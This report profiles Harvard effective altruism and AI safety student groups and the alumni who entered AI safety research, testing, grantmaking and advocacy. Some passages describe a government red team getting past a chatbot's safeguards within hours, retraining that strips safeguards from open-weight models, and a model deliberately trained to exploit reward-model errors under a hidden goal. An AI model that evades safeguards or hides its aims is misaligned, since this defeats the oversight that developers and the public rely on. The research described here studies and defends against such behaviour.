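# Harvard College Effective Altruism alumni and organisers who entered AI safety work

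## What was Harvard College Effective Altruism, and how did it turn towards AI safety?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and then act on what they find. Its first organisations dealt mainly with giving. GiveWell, which recommends charities after studying their results, was founded in 2007, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, in 2009. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed in 2011, and the term "effective altruism" appeared late that year. A student organiser described this history in the Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (2015). By then the movement had three main causes: global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk (threats that could cause human extinction). The organiser listed "unfriendly"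 artificial intelligence first among these threats, before pandemics and nuclear war.

Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is Harvard's undergraduate effective altruism club. It started in 2012 with occasional meet-ups and focused mostly on charity in its early years. Several of its former organisers now work in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

### A club about charity

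Harvard College Effective Altruism was first called Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy. Ben Kuhn, a student of mathematics and computer science, came across it in the spring of his first year. In an interview that Pablo posted on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board, Kuhn recalled that almost everyone else then left and he ended up as president. He was still using the old name in October 2013, in *Philosophy is awesome*, a piece in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. The donors he admired in that piece had given to the Against Malaria Foundation. By the following spring, the club was recruiting as Harvard Effective Altruism.

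Recruiting went badly at first. Kuhn spent three hours pitching the club at a student activities fair and gained one person who came to more than one meeting. In later advice to other student organisers, he blamed his own visible embarrassment and gave most of the credit for the recovery to the arrival of a second leader, John Sturm. Sturm had joined as an ordinary member and took on half the organising, often more. Together they grew the club from one member to a board of ten, with scores of other students regularly attending its talks.

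They found most of their speakers by cold email, and about a fifth of the people they wrote to gave a talk. In one year they had more than ten speakers, including the philosopher Peter Singer and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk.

The club gained a steady membership through a programme that Kuhn and Sturm called the "philanthropy fellowship". The organisers first lined up speakers and an anonymous donor who promised to match whatever the fellows raised. At the year's opening events they announced that fellows would have dinner with the speakers, whose talks were open to everyone. Students filled in a short form, had a brief interview with an organiser and committed to the whole series. The fellows ran a fundraiser at the end of term. The organisers screened out people who had come to promote their own charities and, as Kuhn remembered it, took everyone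 they interviewed. He suspected that the application still mattered because students value a group more when it looks hard to join. Two years later the fellowship had become selective. The Harvard Political Review article records 67 applications for 24 places in spring 2015, and more than 1,500 RSVPs for a talk by Singer that April.

The club also recruited with Giving Games, in which a student receives a dollar and decides which of three charities should get it. In spring 2014 the fellows turned the game into an experiment, which they wrote up in Harvard Effective Altruism's *HEA's Spring 2014 research* (2014). They stood at the exit of Annenberg, the dining hall used mostly by first-year students, and gave each participant one of three sets of charities at random:

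- The control set had three global health and poverty charities, with no mention of cost-effectiveness.
- The "effectiveness" set had the same three, with a line added on how much good each achieved for the money.
- The "speculative" set had one poverty charity, 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk from AI.

After each student chose, a club member asked them to explain their choice, described the club and offered to add them to its email list. In the control group, 36 of 58 students signed up (62.1%), compared with 28 of 59 in the effectiveness group (47.5%) and 26 of 62 in the speculative group (41.9%). Only the difference between the control and speculative groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

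This is weaker evidence about AI than it may look. The speculative set differed from the control set in two charities, so 80,000 Hours, itself an unfamiliar kind of charity, could have caused the drop as much as existential risk did. The fellows also ran four comparisons, and a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after the usual correction for that many. The recruiters were not blind to the conditions either, since each had just discussed the student's choice before asking for an email address. Still, the club said it would bear the result in mind at future games. So in 2014 its organisers had some reason to think that talking to strangers about AI risk would lose them recruits.

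The club's first Effective Altruism Week, in April 2015, had a similar balance. It included a panel on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), a lecture by the economist Daron Acemoğlu on why some countries are poor, and a film screening on existential risk.

### Three groups with similar names

Harvard has had several EA groups at once, so any claim about HCEA's influence on a person depends on which group they belonged to. In 2018, according to Baron and Beal in *EA Boston 2018 Year in Review*, HCEA served the undergraduates, while four of the university's twelve graduate schools had their own active groups: Arts and Sciences, Business, Law, and the Kennedy School of Government. The Harvard University Effective Altruism Student Group sat above these as the university-wide group. Its president that year, Cullen O'Keefe, wrote in *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision*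 (2018) that it covered every Harvard school except the College. Baron and Beal describe it as coordinating the undergraduates too, so the boundary may have been looser in practice. The university-wide group had its own leadership and programmes, including a fellowship in which graduate students advised large donors.

The university-wide group moved towards the long term earlier and more explicitly than the undergraduates did, as far as the records show. O'Keefe wanted it to adopt longtermism, the view that future people matter as much as people alive now, without displacing work on nearer-term problems. Harvard Law School had an AI safety reading group in 2018 and the EA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a technical one, but Baron and Beal saw almost no technical AI safety work in the Boston area.

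The third group is the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), which students started in 2022. It is not an EA organisation, according to *What is Going On With Effective Altruism* (Scott and Wall-Feng, Crimson, 2023), although many members of the undergraduate club worked with it. It has since become the AI Safety Student Team, the name it used for its summer policy fellowship (AISST, 2025).

In this report, an HCEA alumnus is someone with a documented role as an organiser or member of the undergraduate club. The report describes everyone else by the tie they had. Kuhn qualifies as an alumnus, as does Stephen Casper, an HCEA board member who went on to technical AI safety research. O'Keefe does not, because his post was in the university-wide group. Trevor Levin, of the College's class of 2019, was later co-president of that same group, but that post and a Harvard undergraduate degree don't establish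 that he was a member of the club. Fiona Pollack, one of HAIST's two founders, told Scott and Wall-Feng that she had stopped organising for the Harvard EA group, so she had ties to both the EA groups and the safety team.

### The Arete Fellowship

Casper's main contribution to the club was its introductory course, the Arete Fellowship. A Crimson profile, Abugov's *Stephen M. Casper*, credits him with founding it. Casper himself says that the club had run some kind of fellowship since about 2012, but that by spring 2018 nobody was coordinating it and its materials were in disorder. That summer the board made him fellowship chair. He archived the old materials, wrote new ones from scratch and renamed the programme after a Greek word for excellence and virtue.

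The first version of Arete lasted nine weeks. Admission was competitive, and Casper wrote each fellow a personal acceptance letter and tried to have dinner with all of them. Each week fellows did about an hour of reading, filled in a short online form and joined an hour-long discussion over dinner. There were also social events, one-to-one meetings, a Giving Game and a blog post to write. Arete was closer to a small seminar than the philanthropy fellowship, which had used famous guests to attract students. Anyone who knew the basic ideas and was willing to learn the curriculum could lead it.

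In the fellowship's first year, 43 of 45 fellows finished, and about half stayed involved in the club to some degree. Only 68% finished MIT's version of the course, so Harvard's figure may reflect the personal attention as much as the curriculum. It is harder to say what the fellows took from the course. Baron and Beal, whose contributors included Casper, treated Harvard's survey of fellows as invalid because so few had replied.

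The club gave the course materials away, along with a handover document for whoever ran the course next. By the end of the first year, the course had spread to MIT, Duke, Stanford, the University of Houston, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Minerva, and at least seven more groups in the United States and Canada planned to start it that autumn. According to Abugov, more than 25 university groups were using it by December 2020. Whitaker's *A semester long course in EA* describes turning the curriculum into an accredited course at Brown. Columbia EA (2025) was still taking applications for an eight-week fellowship under the Arete name in autumn 2025.

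By spring 2023 the Harvard course had shrunk to seven weeks. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on the second, on global health. The fourth was on animal welfare and the fifth on longtermism. The syllabus also covered AI, with the warning that "AI systems donʼt always do what their developers intend". In the early weeks, fellows learned to decide which problems deserved attention by comparing their importance (scale), tractability (whether effort achieves something) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). They also learned to consider their counterfactual impact by asking what would happen if they did nothing and someone else stepped in.

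This method could lead a student to AI. If future people count equally and will far outnumber those alive today, then a catastrophe that ends the species is worse than almost anything else, because it also prevents all those future lives. If advanced AI might cause such a catastrophe, and few people are working to prevent it, the problem scores very high on importance and neglectedness. The argument is weaker on the probability of the catastrophe and the tractability of the problem, because nobody could measure either the way GiveWell measures the cost of protecting a child from malaria. A student who doubted either could accept the method and still choose to focus on malaria.

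Involvement was much less structured after the seven weeks. Fellows received a $10 gift card to give to a charity, and a second one if they gave $10 of their own. The club held no central meetings, so staying involved meant joining one of its side groups, which covered a narrower range of causes. A member who later led the club's global health work told Scott and Wall-Feng that when the member joined, the club had no major initiative in that field, had only "a couple people" interested in animals, and "was only focused on longtermism and AI". Nikola Jurkovic, then its president, said that the club tried not to present any problem unfairly, but guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else. One member's memory and a president's guess are thin evidence, but the two had different attitudes to the club's priorities and both described a lean towards AI. The club did have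 the resources to support several global health projects once the dissatisfied member took the initiative.

### How the Harvard AI Safety Team began

HAIST grew out of a semester of outreach about existential risk. Organisers ran reading groups, held weekly dinners and handed out copies of *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction from unaligned AI within the next century at one in ten. HCEA had its own reading group on the book, but the safety team was not simply an offshoot of the undergraduate club. HAIST's founders also thanked Levin, from the university-wide group, as indispensable, along with Pollack and Jurkovic.

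Xander Davies and Pollack started the team in spring 2022. They wrote individually to students they knew were interested in AI safety and followed up with each of them, and nearly everyone they approached joined. The rough requirement for joining was "considering career in alignment", where alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people want of it. Newcomers could know very little about the subject as long as they took it seriously. The founders advised groups elsewhere to set a similar bar, even if it left them with only five people.

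The team met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. Nobody had to prepare. Members spent about half of each meeting reading in silence, often from printed copies, and then discussed what they had read, so that everyone had always done the reading. The texts were research papers and forum posts rather than introductions to ethics. They covered:

- surveys of the field of alignment;
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network;
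- "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned even when a false answer would look better;
- gridworlds, small simulated environments in which researchers test whether an AI agent behaves safely.

Visiting researchers gave some lectures, which the founders thought were useful mainly because they showed newer members that people did this work for a living. Davies messaged most members before most meetings. He suspected that small things like this, along with good food and a handsome room, explained a fair amount of the team's success.

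After three months the team had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. Considering such a career was a condition for joining, so this is little evidence that the meetings persuaded people. The founders attributed much of their success to earlier outreach, which had supplied people who were already interested. They also doubted that the format would have worked without a few core members who knew the field well enough to choose the readings.

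EA outreach had already found these students, but the founders of HAIST wanted a separate group with a narrower mission and room for a wider range of motives. Students could find alignment an absorbing technical problem without caring about maximising utility, or even mainly about extinction. HAIST's website and meetings therefore focused heavily on research, with relatively little about existential risk in general. The founders expected research to build members' skills and give them credibility with future employers, and they thought it healthier for a group to work on a frightening problem than only to talk about it. Davies also had a personal reason, which he gave to Nyandoro in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*. He had met the arguments about AI risk after he began doing machine learning research, and he wanted to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research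 that I wish I'd had". In that account his interest came from the research, and he did not mention the EA club.

The founders also named ways the team could do harm. It might introduce students to AI who later did research that led to the deployment of dangerous systems. It might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), and they called this a serious risk that they were trying to reduce. Making the subject more prominent at Harvard might also have unpredictable effects. The first two risks are built into the plan, because the machine learning skills a safety researcher needs are equally useful for making models more powerful.

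### The club in 2026

The undergraduate club now calls itself Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism, or HUEA, an abbreviation also used by the older, unrelated Harvard Undergraduate Economics Association. Its programmes are open to students at any Harvard school, so the old division between the College and the rest of the university is less clear. Arete continues as seven two-hour sessions for groups of five to eight. In the autumn 2025 course that Harvard Effective Altruism advertised, participants spent about half of each session reading the texts, much as HAIST participants had in 2022.

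The larger change is in what students can do afterwards. In 2023 the club had no AI safety programme of its own and left that work to HAIST and neighbouring groups. It now runs the Impact Research Initiative, in which small teams of Harvard and MIT students spend eight weeks on a research question with a mentor and compete for a $1,500 prize. Harvard Effective Altruism lists five areas for it: AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. Two of the five are about AI, a large share but well short of the near-monopoly the dissatisfied member had described. The club also holds weekly dinners, talks, retreats and socials. In its published theory of change, it aims to "expand the pipeline" of people working on the world's most consequential problems, and wants graduates to leave with both the commitment and the skills for such careers. In 2026 it was one of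 several university groups trying out an online introductory fellowship over the summer, a format that, according to *College students you should run a virtual summer EA intro* (2026), works best with incoming first-year students.

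## Which members went into technical research and government testing of AI?

Three people who helped run HCEA later moved into technical work on AI. Stephen Casper studies safeguards as an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School. Nikola Jurkovic tests models at METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Ben Kuhn left a money-transfer company for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Xander Davies, who leads a red team in the British government, and Sam Marks, who also went to Anthropic, have documented ties to HAIST rather than to HCEA.

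### Stephen Casper and open-weight models

Casper was doing AI safety research before he graduated. He studied statistics while he sat on HCEA's board, and his senior thesis dealt with a threat to reinforcement learning systems (which learn by trial and error) that could matter for self-driving cars. In December 2020 he told Abugov that he hoped to go to graduate school and eventually publish machine learning papers at a university or a nonprofit. He has largely followed that plan, working with Harvard's Kreiman Lab and the Center for Human-Compatible AI and earning a PhD in computer science at MIT.

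As a doctoral student, Casper built tools for finding and fixing flaws in how neural networks handle concepts that people can understand, according to Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper*, which also calls him an effective altruist. By April 2025 he had moved to technical AI governance and was a research resident at the UK AI Security Institute, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a contributor page on a Singapore government site. He has since written for the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments, and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper* says he has never worked for "big tech", never will, and has never signed a non-disparagement agreement.

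Much of his recent work concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't take it back or watch how people use it. Users can also undo the usual safeguards with a little more training, because safety training mostly teaches a model to decline certain requests and leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights.

Kyle O'Brien, Casper and eight colleagues, including Davies, tested a different safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Davies's profile at OATML, his Oxford research group, summarises the paper. Earlier methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The team used a multi-stage filter to remove text on dual-use biology (useful for both medicine and weapons) from the training data, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing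 knowledge.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best existing safeguards could withstand. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. The protection has a large gap, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small compared with leading systems, and the tests measured proxies for dangerous knowledge rather than anyone's ability to do harm. Developers have to filter the data before training starts, so the method does nothing for models already in circulation.

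In a May 2026 piece for the research organisation RAND, Casper and his coauthors addressed how much testing each open-weight model needs. The piece, listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper*, calls for "proportional" approaches to evaluating these models.

### Nikola Jurkovic and the length of tasks AI can complete

Jurkovic, HCEA's president in 2023 and a member of the College's class of 2025, earned a degree in "Artificial Intelligence and Society" at Harvard. He is now a member of METR's technical staff, where he runs evaluations, models threats and forecasts AI progress, according to METR's page *Nikola Jurkovic*. METR aims to inform the public about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it access to their models.

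He was one of more than a dozen authors of the paper that introduced METR's best-known measure, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, called the 50% time horizon. The idea is to express an AI system's ability in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

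p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if β were 1, it would be a quarter of h.

An agent with a two-hour time horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so the horizon is not how long the agent works. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

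Part of Jurkovic's job is running these evaluations, which take at least one to two weeks per model. Staff choose the software that gives the model its tools, run about a thousand attempts, and look for cases where the model has cheated the scoring. Several people check each suspicious run before METR publishes a figure.

The first results covered twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

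By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

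*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Jurkovic was one of the eleven contributors. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), using figures from the news site The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

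The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

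It is harder to tell whether METR's tasks resemble real work. METR says they are cleaner than most jobs, and that its human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because Naam used projections, this is stronger evidence against extrapolating METR's chart than against its measurements.

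Results from METR's new open-ended tasks are consistent with Naam's comparison. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These tasks bear on whether advanced AI could speed up AI progress itself, a question Jurkovic had already studied. In March 2025 he, Jared Leibowich and Tom Davidson published interviews with AI researchers on the subject, a study listed in Forethought's *Nikola Jurkovic*. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones, which then do the next round of research faster and leave less time for safety work. If models stay weak at choosing what to study, people will still have to do that work, which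 will slow the loop.

Interviews can only collect opinions about this. By late 2026 METR could examine a company from the inside, and according to Newsroom America's summary, it concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgment.

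### Xander Davies and the British red team

Davies studied computer science at Harvard, where he co-founded and led HAIST. He then joined the founding team of the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023. He founded its group that tests safeguards and now leads its red team, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He has also been a PhD student at Oxford since 2024.

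A red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find weaknesses before someone exploits them. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and often add separate filters. Davies's team tests whether those defences hold against a determined and skilled person. As of May 2026, it had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

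Afterwards the team gives its findings to the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies told the newspaper, adding that companies work with his team to strengthen their systems. The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't force companies to fix the weaknesses. It also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders have little way to tell how many have been fixed. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

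*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Davies and four colleagues, shows how a developer can use the time an attack takes to estimate risk. The paper is also summarised on Davies's OATML page. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is low enough. In the example, a developer's red team first estimates how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate to model how many would-be attackers the effort would deter, and so how much extra harm the AI would make possible. It can repeat the calculation after release as new weaknesses turn up. A safeguard that fails after six hours can therefore still be useful, depending on who is attacking and what else they could use. The developer is hypothetical, so the paper illustrates a form of argument without showing that any real model is safe.

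Davies also helped to build AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, refuse harmful requests. It has 110 plainly malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. It also checks whether agents that have been tricked into complying can still do the tasks competently, because an agent that bungles the job is less dangerous. The researchers found that leading models complied with many of the requests without being tricked.

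Davies may also have been a member of HCEA, since many students belonged to both groups, but these accounts do not establish that he was. His profiles at Oxford and MATS mention only the safety team. Scott and Wall-Feng introduced him as a founder of HAIST in the same article in which they named several HCEA officers.

### Sam Marks and the search for hidden goals

Marks's documented tie is also to HAIST. In autumn 2022 he organised the introductory course that it ran with its sister group at MIT. More than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly reading groups, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on the subject they taught. About 60 participants were still attending near the end of term. That was a much lower share than in the Arete Fellowship's first year, but this course was about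 three times as large, and attendance fell fastest at MIT.

The organisers thought they had taken too long to reach the technical material. Many participants liked the recent work on interpretability best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. Marks went on to do interpretability research and later joined Anthropic.

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal calculations. At each step, a language model represents its text as a long list of numbers. A single number rarely means anything, because the network uses each one for many unrelated things. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to rebuild the list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Researchers then look at which passages activate each pattern. If only flattery activates a pattern, for example, they can give it that rough label and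 check whether it is active when the model gives a suspicious answer.

This matters for safety because a model that behaves well in a test might have the aims its developers wanted, or it might have some other aim that happens to favour passing. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that tests whether models "remain honest and harmless under a broad range of circumstances".

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect a model's hidden goal. They first built a model that had one. During training, a second system called a reward model scores a language model's answers, and it sometimes mistakenly gives high scores to features that don't improve an answer. The researchers taught their model about a list of these mistakes and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others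 on the list that the training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden goal. The three used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to draw out odd behaviour. The fourth team had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only talk to it.

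Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the goal in a single model, and the teams knew there was something to look for. A goal that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data. The fourth team's failure is also a concern for government testers, because the British institute's researchers get no information about how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times.

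### Ben Kuhn's move to Anthropic

Kuhn took the longest route. As a student, he had rebuilt HCEA around talks and charity fundraising. He then spent about eight years at Wave, a money-transfer company whose users include millions of people poorly served by banks, and became its chief technology officer. By the time he left, Wave was handling transfers worth more than 70% of one country's GDP.

Kuhn announced the move in *Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic*, soon after the release of ChatGPT and while Claude was still in a private trial. He wrote that Wave's engineering no longer depended on him and that AI had begun to worry him. In his view, language models were matching people at new tasks faster than anyone had expected, while nobody could guarantee much about their behaviour and the best safety measures were easy to bypass. He looked for an organisation working on alignment that could use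 an experienced engineering manager, and Anthropic stood out.

He is therefore an HCEA alumnus in AI work, though he moved to help run a growing engineering team and didn't yet know what his job would be. He wrote that one argument against going was that Anthropic probably speeds up the race to build powerful AI at least somewhat, and that some of the people he had asked for advice were unsure its safety work made up for that. Much of his confidence in the company came from the judgement of people he trusted, and he expected to need a good while to form his own view.

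## Which members went into AI policy, grantmaking and field-building?

The Harvard organisers who went into AI policy, grantmaking and field-building came mostly from the groups around HCEA rather than the undergraduate club. Trevor Levin and Cullen O'Keefe led the university-wide group, Max Nadeau helped run HAIST, and Holly Elmore organised EA groups at Harvard as a graduate student. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who worked with several of them, came from Stanford.

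People in AI policy work out what governments should require of AI developers and try to persuade governments to require it. Grantmakers decide which researchers and organisations receive a donor's money. Field-builders run the courses, fellowships and offices that bring new people into AI safety. One person can easily do all three kinds of work, as Levin has.

### Levin and Nadeau as grantmakers

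After earning a Harvard degree in social studies, Levin worked for a nonprofit housing developer, then returned to Harvard to study law and government. He expected a fairly general policy career. He wrote on the EA Forum in 2022, as tlevin, that a retreat for group organisers had made building the EA community one of his top two priorities. A later retreat moved him from "probably will work in biosecurity" to AI policy or work supporting the EA movement.

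Trevor Levin spent a summer as a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), directed governance programmes for HAIST and its MIT counterpart, and helped to found the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that supports both groups. In June 2023 he joined Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the main funder of these student groups. He is now a Program Officer there and works on grants and strategy for US AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Trevor Levin*. Caleb Watney has overseen that work as managing director of public policy since July 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

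Grantmakers often fund expertise years before anyone needs it. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and still funds it. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood was one of two main outside groups OpenAI called on when AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Grants that train people are harder to judge. Posting on the forum in a personal capacity, Levin defended Horizon, a fellowship for people entering US technology policy, against the complaint that its fellows had published little of note. He thought the better measures were where fellows ended up soon afterwards and how good they were. He had looked into their quality and thought they were good on average, but admitted that he could share little of the evidence and that this was not a very satisfying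 answer. Outsiders can check where fellows ended up, but that shows only that they got jobs, and some might have got similar jobs anyway.

Policy work also has an unusual funding problem. American donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to political campaigns or to the advocacy groups known as 501(c)(4)s. Levin's example is a single San Franciscan who earns $500,000 and pays a marginal tax rate of 42.53%. If this person is willing to give up $10,000 of after-tax income, a charity can receive

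$10,000 / (1 − 0.4253) ≈ $17,400,

and an employer who matches the gift doubles that to about $34,800. An advocacy group would get only the original $10,000. It might seem that everyone should give to charities, but Levin's point is about comparative advantage. If many other donors have employers who match their gifts, then someone whose employer doesn't is relatively well placed to fund advocacy, even though the tax deduction is still worth having. The argument depends on his guess that much of the money from individual EA donors does come with a match.

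Nadeau came to the same funder from a more technical background. He earned a computer science degree at Harvard College, studied how image classifiers and language models work internally, and organised courses and residencies for new AI safety researchers. He joined in October 2023 and is an Associate Program Officer for technical AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *Max Nadeau*.

His documented Harvard role was in HAIST. Its founders thanked him in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* for a guest lecture, and Nyandoro reported in The Harvard Crimson that he was HAIST's deputy director by March 2023. He told Nyandoro that economic or military competition could push developers to release dangerous models early. None of these accounts mentions a role for him in HCEA, so his career is evidence about HAIST rather than HCEA.

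### O'Keefe and AI that obeys the law

O'Keefe graduated from Harvard Law School in 2019, at the end of his year as president of the university-wide group. He then spent four and a half years in policy and legal jobs at OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*. He is now Managing Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent research organisation, and leads its Legal Frontiers team, according to LawAI's *Cullen O'Keefe*.

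Some of his research concerns how a government could regulate advanced AI. GovAI's *Cullen O'Keefe* page features a paper on computing power, which has driven much of recent AI progress. Governments could try to control who gets large amounts of it, though this may create new risks, according to the paper's summary.

His more distinctive idea is that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. An agent that always obeys its user will commit a crime if told to. Human employees can refuse such an order, and they know they may be punished if they don't. Software doesn't fear punishment, so the restraint has to come from its design or from rules on the people who deploy it. In *Law-following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues call for technical, legal and policy research on how to make agents follow the law, and emphasise governments' growing use of AI. They present the article as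 a first step. One difficulty is that lawyers often disagree about what the law requires, and an agent would have to act before a court had settled the question.

LawAI held a workshop on the idea in 2025 and published the proceedings in May 2026. O'Keefe has also published recently on AI in the executive branch and, in November 2026, on how AI that nobody can monitor threatens accountability. LawAI's core staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

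O'Keefe is not LawAI's only connection to Harvard. Its founders met as students at Harvard Law School, according to *Getting into AI law and policy*, a careers guide from the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association. But HCEA did not cover the law school, and the guide does not say that an EA group introduced the founders.

### Elmore and the campaign for a pause

Elmore took a very different view of what AI safety needs. She organised for Harvard EA from 2014 to 2020 while working on a PhD in evolutionary biology, and says she helped keep the university's EA groups going when they had few activities. In *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, O'Keefe named her among the people who had most influenced his thinking. She later studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, but came to doubt that the cause was promising.

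In July 2023 she asked donors on Manifund, a funding site, for $85,000 to spend six months organising public support for a moratorium on advanced AI. She argued that companies had better access to politicians than safety advocates did, but that politicians also respond to voters, many of whom already favoured a pause. She thought alignment was too complicated for a mass campaign, but "Pause until it's safe" was simple enough, and people were unlikely to mistake it for support for something harmful.

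Elmore considered "hardware overhang" the main technical objection to a moratorium. If a moratorium stopped companies from using more computing power but researchers kept improving their algorithms, AI could suddenly become much more capable once the moratorium ended. She took this seriously but still preferred a moratorium, because she did not expect anyone to solve alignment without more time and thought governments could eventually police algorithms too, though with more difficulty. Others feared that an extreme demand would hurt moderate ones, but she expected it to make them look more reasonable.

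She later founded PauseAI US and is its executive director. It campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. In *PauseCon US*, the group invited volunteers to Washington in April 2026 for a day of training, meetings with their representatives in Congress and what it expected to be its largest demonstration yet, outside the Capitol. PauseAI US had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000 when Elmore wrote *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.

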